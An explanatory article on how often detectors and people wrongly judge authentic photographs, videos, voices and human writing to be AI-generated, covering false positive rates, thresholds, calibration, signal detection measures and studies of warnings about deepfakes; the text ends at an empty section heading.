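# Authentic Media and Human Writing Wrongly Judged to Be AI-Generated

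## Authentic material, false positives and thresholds

Generative AI can now produce text, images, audio and video that many people cannot tell from the real thing. Teachers, editors and ordinary readers therefore often have to judge whether a person or a program made something. Some rely on their own senses, while others use a detector, software that scores how likely an item is to be AI-generated. Both people and detectors make mistakes, and they sometimes judge work made without AI, such as a student's own essay or a press photograph, to be AI-generated.

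Authentic material here means an image, recording or text that a camera, microphone or person made without generative AI. Photographs with AI retouching and essays with AI-corrected grammar are disputed cases that need separate treatment. A flag is a classification of an item as AI-generated, by a person or a detector. A false positive is authentic material that receives a flag.

### The four outcomes

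An item is either authentic or AI-generated, and a judge either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 items, half of them authentic, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 25 (false positives) | 475 | 500 |
| AI-generated | 400 | 100 (misses) | 500 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of authentic items that the detector flags, here 25 out of 500, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of AI-generated items that it fails to flag, here 100 out of 500, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated items that it does flag, here 80%. Research papers often call the detection rate "recall", "sensitivity" or "true positive rate", and the miss rate "false negative rate". Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, here 475 authentic and 400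 AI-generated items out of 1,000, or 87.5%.

None of these figures gives the chance that a flagged item is AI-generated. That also depends on how common AI-generated items are among the items the detector checks.

Companies like to advertise accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how often real items are called fake. Suppose two judges each look at 100 real photographs and 100 fakes. The first accepts 80 of the real photographs and catches 40 of the fakes, while the second accepts 40 and catches 80. Both are right 120 times out of 200, an accuracy of 60%, but the first has called 20 real photographs fake and the second 60. Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. With 180 real photographs and 20 fakes, the same two judges would score 76% and 44%, and someone who accepted everything without looking would score 90%.

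Researchers often correct for the mix by averaging the share of authentic items judged correctly and the share of AI-generated items judged correctly. The result, balanced accuracy, still does not show which error a judge tends to make. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested image detectors on fakes that had circulated online and on genuine photographs of similar subjects. Two detectors, FakeVLM and PE-518, had similar balanced accuracy, at 58.5% and 60.6%. But FakeVLM flagged 49.5% of the genuine photographs and missed a third of the fakes, while PE-518 flagged 1.7% of the genuine photographs and missed 77% of the fakes. Detectors with better scores can also differ in this way. In *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), UniFD and LaDeDa were each right about 73% of the time, but UniFD flagged 26.7% of the real images and LaDeDa 8.3%.

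Some detectors give more than two answers, so filling in the four cells can require deciding how to count the extra ones. Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial text detectors, sometimes return "Mixed" for a document that seems part human and part AI. The research group Epoch AI tested detectors on wholly human and wholly AI-written passages, and counted "Mixed" as an error on both. Had it counted "Mixed" as a successful detection, Pangram's miss rate on AI text that imitated a particular author would have fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%. The choice can matter more for human text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags and also accepting low-confidence verdicts raised the FPR per essay about tenfold.

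### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each item a score, for instance between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like AI output. They then flag every item that scores at or above a threshold and pass the rest.

Imagine ten essays. The five by people score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. The five by an AI score 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The results depend on where the threshold sits:

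| Threshold | Human essays flagged | AI essays missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Every row uses the same detector. Raising the threshold reduces false positives only by increasing misses, and lowering it does the reverse. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, the FPR is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* for an authentic item, and the miss rate is the probability that *s* < *t* for an AI-generated one.

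The trade-off is steeper when the two groups of scores overlap more. A common measure of the overlap is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. In the example, the AI essay has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88 whatever the threshold.

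Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured the trade-off between false positives and misses using 1,992 human passages and AI-written counterparts to each. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the FPR of the commercial detector OriginalityAI fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, while its miss rate on text by the model Claude Opus 4 rose from 30% to 42%. Pangram's scores for human and AI text were so far apart that the threshold hardly mattered, and its FPR never exceeded 0.1% and its miss rate never exceeded 4%. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, missed less than 5% of the AI passages at every threshold but also flagged roughly 90% or more of the human passages.

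Testers usually pick a threshold by calibration. They score a large set of items known to be human and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, often 1%, scores above it. A raw threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 means little because every detector has its own scale. *IdeaLens* (2026), which introduces a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, points out that a threshold has meaning only together with the FPR it produces. Its calibration set contained 80,000 human documents. Low target rates require large samples, and *IdeaLens* fits a threshold only where at least 25 false positives are expected, which takes 2,500 human documents for a target of 1%. Jabarian and Imas recommend that institutions first decide the highest FPR they will tolerate (a "policy cap") and then compare how much AI text each detector misses under that cap.

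A detector's calibrated false positive rate holds only for material like the calibration set. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, almost none of which could contain AI text. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones as AI-generated.

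The FPR also depends on whether a detector judges whole documents or single sentences. Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, puts the FPR of Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, at under 1% for documents but about 4% for sentences. A person's risk of a false flag also rises with each test. Someone who submits five essays to a detector with a 1% FPR has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

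Even a correct FPR is little use for judging a detector without its miss rate. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and calibrated detectors to flag 1% of the human originals. At that same FPR, detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by one new Meta model but only 3.8% of those by the next, Muse-Glimmer. In the same study, Pangram flagged just 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 80% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

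Nakajima and Mizuno also tried to close the gap by running 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagging an abstract if any of them fired. This caught nearly all the rewrites but raised the FPR from 1% to 11.9%, or about one human abstract in eight. The FPR would have been about 21% if the detectors' errors were independent, but they flagged some of the same abstracts. A single detector that they trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts and missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

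Choosing between the two errors also means choosing who is harmed. A false positive harms the maker of the authentic item, such as a student who has to defend their own essay. The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the site of a strike in Tehran in March 2026, and Tech Policy Press describes how a user on X then posted "heatmaps" and chatbot answers as proof that the pictures were AI-generated. Witnesses can lose their evidence in the same way. An article for EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes how people dismissed genuine pictures by residents of Tehran in June 2025 as fakes. A miss harms the audience that believes the fake, and sometimes the outlet that passes it on. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, recount how AI-generated pictures of the Iran war deceived several newsrooms, including that of their own broadcaster, DW.

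Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) that the company tests to keep false positives under 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI-written text as a result.

### How researchers know that an item is authentic

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing where each item came from without relying on a detector. For text, the simplest evidence is a date. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and before then few people had a tool that could write a passable essay. Jabarian and Imas used only human text from before 2020. Epoch AI took 495 passages by 99 established writers from archived copies, mostly web snapshots from before 2022, and checked the wording and publication date against the archive. The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied include some from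 a cycle whose deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release.

A date before 2022 does not guarantee that a page was written by a human, because some text from earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 was already on the web. Visokay and colleagues, who treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a false positive, tested how much this mattered by running a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that their own open detector had flagged. Both detectors come from the same company, but the check is still informative because Pangram 4 had missed only 4% of the known AI texts that the open detector caught. If the 1,593 pages had contained much AI text, Pangram 4 should have found it.

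A date cannot show that recent writing is human. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, so a page from that month may or may not be entirely human-written. Isley and colleagues could check GPTZero's false positive rate on old essays but could not estimate its miss rate on new ones, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Old text may also be a poor proxy for new text, so Visokay and colleagues let detector error rates in their model drift after 2022.

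There are substitutes, each with a weakness. Researchers can recruit people to write without AI under observation, but such collections are small; one that Visokay and colleagues used has 95 unassisted texts. Software can record the writing process, as *Humanly* (2026) proposes. This gives better evidence than the finished text does, although a writer could still retype a chatbot's answer. Testers can also treat another detector's labels as correct. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) does this for 1,000 American news articles from November 10 and 11, 2026, of which Pangram 4.1 had labelled 188 as AI and 812 as human. Against those labels, the language model Claude Fable 5.2 had an "FPR" of 1.8%, but this figure measures disagreement with Pangram, which could be wrong about any given article.

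The evidence that a photograph is authentic is usually its known source. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors on 15 pictures from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Yu and colleagues assembled 638 photographs with photographer credits, editorial records or archival attribution, without using a detector to choose them. Fifteen pictures are enough to prove that false positives happen, but not that a detector never produces them, because a detector that flags none of the 15 could still have a true false positive rate as high as 18%.

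Older photographs are as certain to be authentic as older text, but they make a poor test. Lee and colleagues point out that the standard collections of real images are often outdated and do not resemble the sharp, high-resolution pictures that current phones take, so a detector trained on them may misjudge a modern photograph. When recent pictures have no documented source, testers must rely on human judgement. *MIRAGE* (2025), a collection with images from 2022 to 2025, kept only pictures on which three trained annotators agreed with each other and with the source website's label. This removes labelling mistakes, but it also removes the real photographs that look most like fakes, which a detector is most likely to flag. An FPR measured on the remaining pictures is therefore probably too low.

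Even a picture straight from a camera can now contain AI-generated detail. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) explains that some phones use generative models while taking the picture, mainly for digital zoom and in low light, to fill in what the lens did not capture. In one of the paper's examples, the zoom changes the R and M on a car's licence plate to A and N, and the photographer would have no reason to suspect it.

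## Weak discrimination and suspicion in human judgement

A person who calls a real photograph fake may be unable to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, or may see the difference fairly well but answer "fake" whenever they have a doubt. Both problems raise the FPR, so the cause is not clear from the FPR alone. Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made from uncertain evidence.

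### Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c)

The method treats "AI" as the signal that a judge tries to detect. H is the judge's detection rate and F is the judge's FPR. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a share of 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

The formulas come from a simple model of judging. Each item gives the viewer an impression of how artificial it looks. Impressions of real items follow a bell curve around one average, and impressions of AI items follow one around a higher average. The viewer says "AI" whenever an impression exceeds their threshold. d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and c is the distance from the midpoint between them to the threshold. A detector also compares scores with a threshold, but researchers can't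 read a person's scores directly and have to infer them from the answers.

A d′ of 0 means that the viewer is guessing. A c of 0 means that the viewer errs equally often on real and AI items, a positive c means a leaning towards "real", and a negative c a leaning towards "AI". If Φ is the reverse of z, turning a position on the curve back into a share, then the FPR follows from the two numbers:

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

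Suppose one judge has a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5, and another has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. Both judge 31% of real items to be AI-generated. The suspicious judge catches 93% of the AI items, while the neutral one, who is worse at telling real from AI, catches 69%.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 1,667 adults on the same pictures, and its results include cases of both weak discrimination and suspicion. Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.4, compared with 2.3 for people in their twenties, and caught every AI portrait. It also flagged 22.7% of the real photographs, because it was biased toward answering "AI" (c = −0.97). People in their twenties had a c near zero and were right 88.5% of the time, so they flagged only about 12% of the real photographs. People in their sixties also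 had a c near zero, but they were right only 66% of the time and flagged roughly a third.

Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) can also change separately. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a training experiment in which d′ rose by 0.36 while c barely changed.

### Two worked examples

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real and half AI-generated. The real clips came from stock and archive footage. Six of the AI clips were made by animating a still image, six by extending the frame of a real video ("outpainting"), and six by generating a video from a written description.

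Viewers were right about 64% of the real clips, so F is 0.36. They recognised 79% of the animated stills, 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of the text-generated ones, which average to an H of 0.57. Since z(0.57) is about 0.18 and z(0.36) is about −0.36:

d′ ≈ 0.18 + 0.36 ≈ 0.5

c ≈ −½ (0.18 − 0.36) ≈ +0.1

Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 43% of the AI clips real. They answered "real" 53.5% of the time overall, so if they leaned at all, it was slightly towards "real". Sarfraz and colleagues instead conclude that viewers had a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, and they point to the many real clips that viewers called AI. Weak discrimination is enough to explain those errors, because a neutral viewer with the same d′ would have called 39% of the real clips AI, slightly more than these viewers did.

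Nature scenes are an exception. Viewers leaned towards "AI" on these, though this rests on six AI clips. They judged only 48% of the real clips correctly, so F is 0.52. They identified 61% of the outpainted clips and at least 75% of the animated ones. Even if they identified just a fifth of the text-generated ones, H would also be about 0.52 and c would be below zero.

The second example uses news photographs. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on a collection of pictures called RRDataset. One group judged everyday pictures, and the other judged "special scenarios" such as wars, disasters and political events. The real pictures of these scenarios came from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the Red Cross. People saw original files, copies that had passed through several social media platforms, and "re-digitised"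 copies scanned from paper or photographed from a screen. They had no time limit and worked on a good display.

Participants wrongly judged 20% of the real images to be AI-generated in the everyday group and 21% in the special-scenario group. They recognised 58% of the everyday AI images but only 40% of the special-scenario ones.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | 0.58 | 0.20 | 1.05 | +0.32 |
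| Special scenarios | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.56 | +0.54 |

Both groups leaned towards answering "real". The special-scenario group was much worse at telling the images apart, but its FPR was almost the same as the other group's because it accepted more images as real. A viewer with that group's d′ and no bias towards either answer would have flagged 39% of the genuine news pictures.

Li and colleagues also asked participants which answer they tended to choose when they could not decide. In the everyday group 70% said "AI", as did 89% of the special-scenario group, which Li and colleagues call a crisis of trust. But the same people said "AI" for only 39% of the everyday images and 30% of the special-scenario ones, although half the images in each set were AI-generated. For re-digitised images, people felt at least somewhat certain in only 22.7% of their answers, yet they still said "AI" only about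 a third of the time. Perhaps they seldom felt completely undecided, or perhaps they did not follow the rule they described. Either way, how suspicious people say they are is a poor guide to how many real images they will flag.

These values of d′ and c for video clips and RRDataset are estimated from group averages, which can mislead. If two viewers each have a d′ of 2, but one leans towards "AI" (c = −0.5) and the other towards "real" (c = +0.5), calculating from their average rates gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of 0. This understates their skill and hides both leanings.

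Researchers who have each person's answers can avoid this, but they then have to adjust perfect scores, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction sets H to (hits + 0.5) / (number of AI items + 1), so someone who identifies all 10 AI items scores 95% instead of 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people guessing which of their teammates were AI. Averaging over individuals and pooling everyone's answers can give similar results. For the people in their twenties, Kim and colleagues got a d′ of 2.33 by averaging and 2.41 by pooling.

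### How often people flag real images

The largest studies are online quizzes. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Microsoft researchers Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements from a quiz that 12,500 people played in the first week of August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time overall, and in 121,735 of their 193,779 judgements of AI images. That leaves about 93,000 judgements of real images, of which about 38,000 were wrong, so players mistook real images for AI-generated ones roughly 40% of the time. Their response bias (c) was close to zero.

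Players were right less than 20% of the time on only three of the more than 1,000 images, and all three were real photographs from the US national archives. The one they misjudged most often, which 12.6% got right, shows American soldiers in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of the camera's fast shutter. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have come to associate AI with polished, studio-like pictures. If so, a professional photographer with good light and equipment is more likely to have real pictures judged AI-generated than someone with a phone. Players did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes, which Sarfraz's viewers also found difficult.

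In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected almost 750,000 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website. The main phase used 149 real photographs, each with a confirmed date, photographer and publisher, and 450 AI images that the team chose as the most realistic of more than 3,000. When images that over 90% of people judged correctly were excluded, accuracy was 74% on real photographs and 76% on AI images. Accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92%.

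People correctly identified some AI images 99% of the time, but no real photograph reached that level. Kamali and colleagues explain that an AI image can contain a definite mistake, such as an extra finger, while a real photograph seldom contains anything that proves it is real. Longer viewing also helped more with AI images. Accuracy was about 72% for both kinds after one second and about 77% after five. With 20 seconds, it reached 82% for AI images, but for real photographs it had stopped improving at around five seconds.

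People do better on some material. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the experiment behind the human figures in the portrait study. Participants judged real faces and copies that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 made of them in July 2025, and were right about 85% of the time. People on phones scored 3.65 percentage points lower than people on computers. On phones, correct answers of "real" took about half a second longer than correct answers of "AI", as one would expect if a single flaw is enough to identify an AI image but finding none does not prove that a face is real.

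People also suspect some kinds of real photographs more than others. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested photographs of the kind that people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and damaged parcels. Its 136 participants, none recruited for forensic expertise, rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and accepted 34.6% of the fakes. These rates show almost no overall bias, but participants leaned in opposite directions on different kinds of photograph. They called 51.3% of genuine receipts AI-generated, about the rate expected from random guessing, and missed only 29.1% of the fake ones, which gives a c of about −0.3. For damaged electronics, they flagged 31.2% of the real pictures and missed 43.1% of the fakes, which gives a c of about +0.2.

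Pavão (2025) set one of the harder tests in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, pairing real photographs of men and women with the most convincing images he could get from the image generator Midjourney. His 165 participants were right about 56% of the real photographs and 52% of the AI ones.

The table compares these results. The last column gives the share of real items that a neutral judge with the same d′ would have flagged.

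| Study | Items | H | F | d′ | c | F if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.1 | 0.0 | 15% |
| Kamali and colleagues | Pictures of people | 76% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | Everyday images | 58% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.3 | 30% |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs | 65% | 36% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 35% |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed images | 63% | 41% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 39% |
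| Li and colleagues | News events | 40% | 21% | 0.6 | +0.5 | 39% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video clips | 57% | 36% | 0.5 | +0.1 | 39% |
| Pavão | Hard portraits | 52% | 44% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 46% |

In most rows F is close to the neutral judge's figure, so weak discrimination accounts for nearly all the flags on real items. Only the RRDataset groups show a clear leaning, and they lean toward judging images real, which reduces the flags on real images. The rows are not a fair ranking of people, because each team chose its own fakes and some deliberately kept the hardest.

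### When fakes look more real than reality

In some tests people call real items AI more often than they call AI items AI, so H is smaller than F and d′ is negative. The best-known case concerns faces. In 2023 Miller and colleagues introduced the term "AI hyperrealism" for their finding that people judged real faces to be human less often than they did AI-generated faces. Kim and Kim note that the effect was strongest for white faces. Someone who guesses at random has a d′ of zero, so a negative d′ means that people notice some difference between the two groups of faces but take it as evidence for the wrong answer.

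Hyperrealism depends on the generator and the viewer, and it does not hold for every AI face. Most people could distinguish the 2025 portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 from real ones, and adults in their twenties could do it well.

The same reversal can turn up in other material. Before Li and colleagues showed their special-scenario group any examples, the group called 35% of the re-digitised real pictures (those printed and scanned, or photographed off a screen) AI, but only 29% of the re-digitised AI pictures. After people had seen a few examples, the reversal vanished, and they flagged only 13% of the re-digitised real pictures. In Sarfraz's experiment, viewers called 52% of the real nature clips AI but only 43% of all the text-generated clips, although the two sets cover different subjects.

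The evidence points to a milder problem for voices. Lavan and colleagues (2025) conclude that voice clones sound realistic but are "not (yet) hyperrealistic".

### What pooled accuracy hides

Most studies of human detection do not report results in a form that allows these calculations. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of how well people distinguish AI text, images and voices from human ones. It concludes that people on average do not reliably do better than chance, and 17 of the 30 studies report much the same about their own participants.

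To enter the review, a study had to report overall accuracy, but not separate accuracy for human and AI items. Only one of the 30 entries in the review's table of findings gives a figure for human-made items alone. If half the items are AI-generated, H − F = 2A − 1, where A is overall accuracy, H is the share of AI items judged to be AI-generated, and F is the share of human items judged to be AI-generated. Accuracy therefore fixes only the gap between H and F. One study in the review found that medical school admissions readers were right 56% of the time about whether a personal statement was written by a human or AI. If half the statements were AI-written, H was 12 percentage points above F, but F could have been anything from 0% to 88%.

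The one entry with separate figures is a study in which Fiedler and Döpke asked 63 university lecturers to judge excerpts resembling German academic theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. These rates happen to match those for Sarfraz's video clips, so d′ is again about 0.5 and c about +0.1. Despite this slight lean towards "human", the lecturers attributed 36% of the human-written excerpts to AI.

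The missing figure also matters in another entry, in which twenty language instructors recognised machine translations only 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. They may have found the machine's work more human than a person's, which would be hyperrealism, or they may have called nearly everything human. A student who translated the text without help would be at risk of false suspicion in the first case but safe in the second. Only the instructors' answers about human translations could show which explanation is right.

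Listeners also misjudge voices. All three voice studies in the review found accuracy above chance, and in one of them Korean listeners correctly identified whether a voice was genuine or AI-generated in 75.4% of trials. If half of the voices were AI-generated and the listeners did not favor either answer, they judged about a quarter of the genuine voices to be AI-generated.

Ramos's conclusion that people perform at chance also partly reflects small samples. The review treats the number of judges as the sample size, and many studies had fewer than 30 judges, so even fairly good accuracy often could not be statistically distinguished from 50%. Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, and the review does not include Kamali's experiment, in which tens of thousands of people did clearly better than chance.

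Studies of text that do report d′ find that people have some ability to detect AI writing. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 785 people in the United States, India and Singapore rate how likely online posts were to be AI-generated. The average d′ was 1.64. A neutral judge with that d′ is right 79% of the time, so Shen and colleagues understate the result when they describe it as slightly better than guessing. The d′ was 2.83 for social media posts with both words and pictures, but 0.87 for posts with words alone. A neutral reader with a d′ of 0.87 would wrongly flag about a third of human-written posts as AI-generated. The participants leaned towards answering "human", so they probably flagged fewer.

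*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports a version of the Turing test in which interrogators tried to tell a person's answers from a language model's. They did better than chance, but familiarity with AI did not obviously help, since neither d′ nor c varied with how much they said they used chatbots. Here c measures a preference for one of two positions, not for "AI" over "human", so its values are not comparable with those in the table.

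Readers sometimes misjudge text because they rely on misleading cues. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although such mistakes are common in human writing.

### Too suspicious or too trusting?

Some think AI has made people so suspicious that they reject genuine material, while others think people still believe most of what they see and that fakes are the main danger.

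On response bias, most of the measurements favour the second account. Kim and Kim report that earlier research on deepfakes found a bias towards accepting material as authentic. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), an early test with AI photographs, people called 44.2% of the AI images real and 33.1% of the real ones AI, a c of about +0.15. The later RRDataset groups and Shen's participants also leaned towards "real", while the large quizzes of 2024 were close to neutral. In all these experiments, people were told that some items were fake and asked to judge each one. That probably made them more alert than they are when scrolling through a feed, where, as Pavão points out, people look at a picture for a fraction of a second, often without considering that it could be synthetic.

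There is less evidence that suspicion is growing, but it includes the only study here that follows one group of people over time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) examined a year of posts from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and videos are real. In some posts the submitter knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. After 12 hours a bot publishes the balance of opinion, along with the answer if the submitter has supplied it. Elmas found 285 challenges with both. The forum flagged 55 of the 166 real items as AI (33%) and missed 24 of the 119 AI items (20%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.2. A crowd with the same d′ but no bias towards either answer would have flagged 26% of the real items, so suspicion added about seven percentage points.

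Over the year, the odds that the forum would flag a real item as AI rose by about 16% a month. The odds that it would recognise an AI item rose at nearly the same rate, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Because members became more likely to flag both kinds of item, the change fits a lower threshold for calling something AI rather than a declining ability to tell the two apart.

A forum for spotting fakes attracts people who expect to find them, and members who want to challenge the others have a reason to post real photographs that look artificial. The kinds of posts may also have changed during the year. The trend is therefore good evidence about r/RealOrAI but weaker evidence about the public.

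Data from Kamali's website weakly suggest that suspicion can be a first reaction. Visitors began by calling 63% of images fake, and this excess faded after a few images. The mix of images may partly explain the initial excess, because three-quarters of the 599 images were AI-generated and the website did not balance real and AI-generated images until May 2024. However, an unchanging mix would not explain why the figure fell.

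Both accounts can be true of the same people. The special-scenario group in RRDataset accepted 60% of the AI images as real and still called one in five genuine news pictures fake. Asking such viewers to be more trusting would not solve the problem, because with a d′ of 0.56 they could lower the FPR to 5% only by moving c to about +1.4, and they would then accept 86% of the AI images.

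## How warnings, training and false claims of fakery affect trust in genuine media

Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) can both change. Someone may judge a genuine video differently because of a notice about deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things that people never said or did), a poor recording, a lesson in spotting fakes or a politician's denial. If the influence raises d′, people can flag fewer authentic items as fake without accepting more fakes. If it only lowers c, they catch more fakes but also flag more authentic items.

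### Warnings

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed about 1,100 British adults five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five genuine clips, and a second group saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. Neither group was warned. Afterwards 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, and both groups named the same genuine clip most often. Younger people and people who already knew about deepfakes were more suspicious but no better at detection. They reported oddities more often, and the presence of a real deepfake made no significant difference to how often they did so.

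The third group saw the same clips as the second after reading that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone. Another 45% picked more than one clip, and so accused at least one genuine clip. Among those who picked a single clip, 60.7% chose a genuine one, compared with the 80% expected from random choice. They did better than chance but still mostly accused real footage. A viewer with a d′ of about 0.7 who always chose the most suspicious-looking of the five clips would do equally well. That is close to how viewers of news photographs and video clips did in earlier experiments.

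Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have increased scepticism about every clip. Their design cannot show whether it did, because the unwarned groups answered a different question and had not been told to find a fake. Better evidence comes from experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, which Lewis and colleagues cite. A general notice that deepfakes exist biased people towards disbelieving the political videos that came with it, whether real or fake.

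Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, filmed a scene and made a deepfake of it to test warnings on both. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe. The deepfake had the same script with another actor's face. Before watching, some people saw no warning, some saw a general warning that deepfake videos exist, and some saw a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake, which was false for the real video.

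Afterwards they rated how likely the video was to be a deepfake and how likely the man was to be guilty, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The average ratings were:

| Video | Warning | Is it a deepfake? | Is he guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 0.33 | 2.18 |
| Real | General | −0.18 | 1.49 |
| Real | Specific (false) | 0.97 | 1.29 |
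| Deepfake | None | 0.27 | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Deepfake | Specific (true) | 1.88 | 0.62 |

Without a warning, people could not tell the two videos apart. The false label moved the average rating of the real video from "impossible to say" to "maybe yes". Clark and Lewandowsky compared the false label with the general warning and found a gap of 1.15 points, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the false label and no warning was smaller, at 0.64 points, and they report no test of it.

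The general warning made people give less weight to a genuine confession, even though it did not make them more likely to call the video a deepfake. Their belief in the man's guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against using general warnings.

Their third experiment, run in September 2024 with 223 British participants, was more reassuring about specific labels. An actor played a vegan influencer who confesses to having eaten meat, and an AI tool produced the deepfake version from a three-minute video of the same actor. The false label barely changed belief that the real video was fake, which went from −0.60 to −0.39 (p = 0.518). With the label, 79% still concluded from the real video that she had eaten meat, compared with 83% without it.

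Each version in that experiment had only 50 to 60 viewers, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one. Perhaps the label mattered less because viewers already had an opinion. Without a warning, people leaned towards thinking the influencer's real video was genuine, whereas they had been undecided about the official's. People also seem to check a label against what they see. Of the 30 participants who correctly believed the influencer's deepfake was fake after the warning, 24 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, and only six mentioned the warning.

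A warning about a deepfake can also lower trust in the material around it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a deepfake of a woman accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. In one experiment, a narrator introduced her as either a respected doctor or someone with fraud convictions. People warned that the video was a deepfake also rated the narrator's information as less reliable. That may have been sensible, since the introduction was part of the video they were warned about. Each person saw only one video, so the experiment cannot show whether distrust spreads to separate, genuine ones. Spearing and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that labels on AI content lowered trust in both true and false information, while others found that people took the absence of a label as a sign of accuracy.

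### Picture and sound quality

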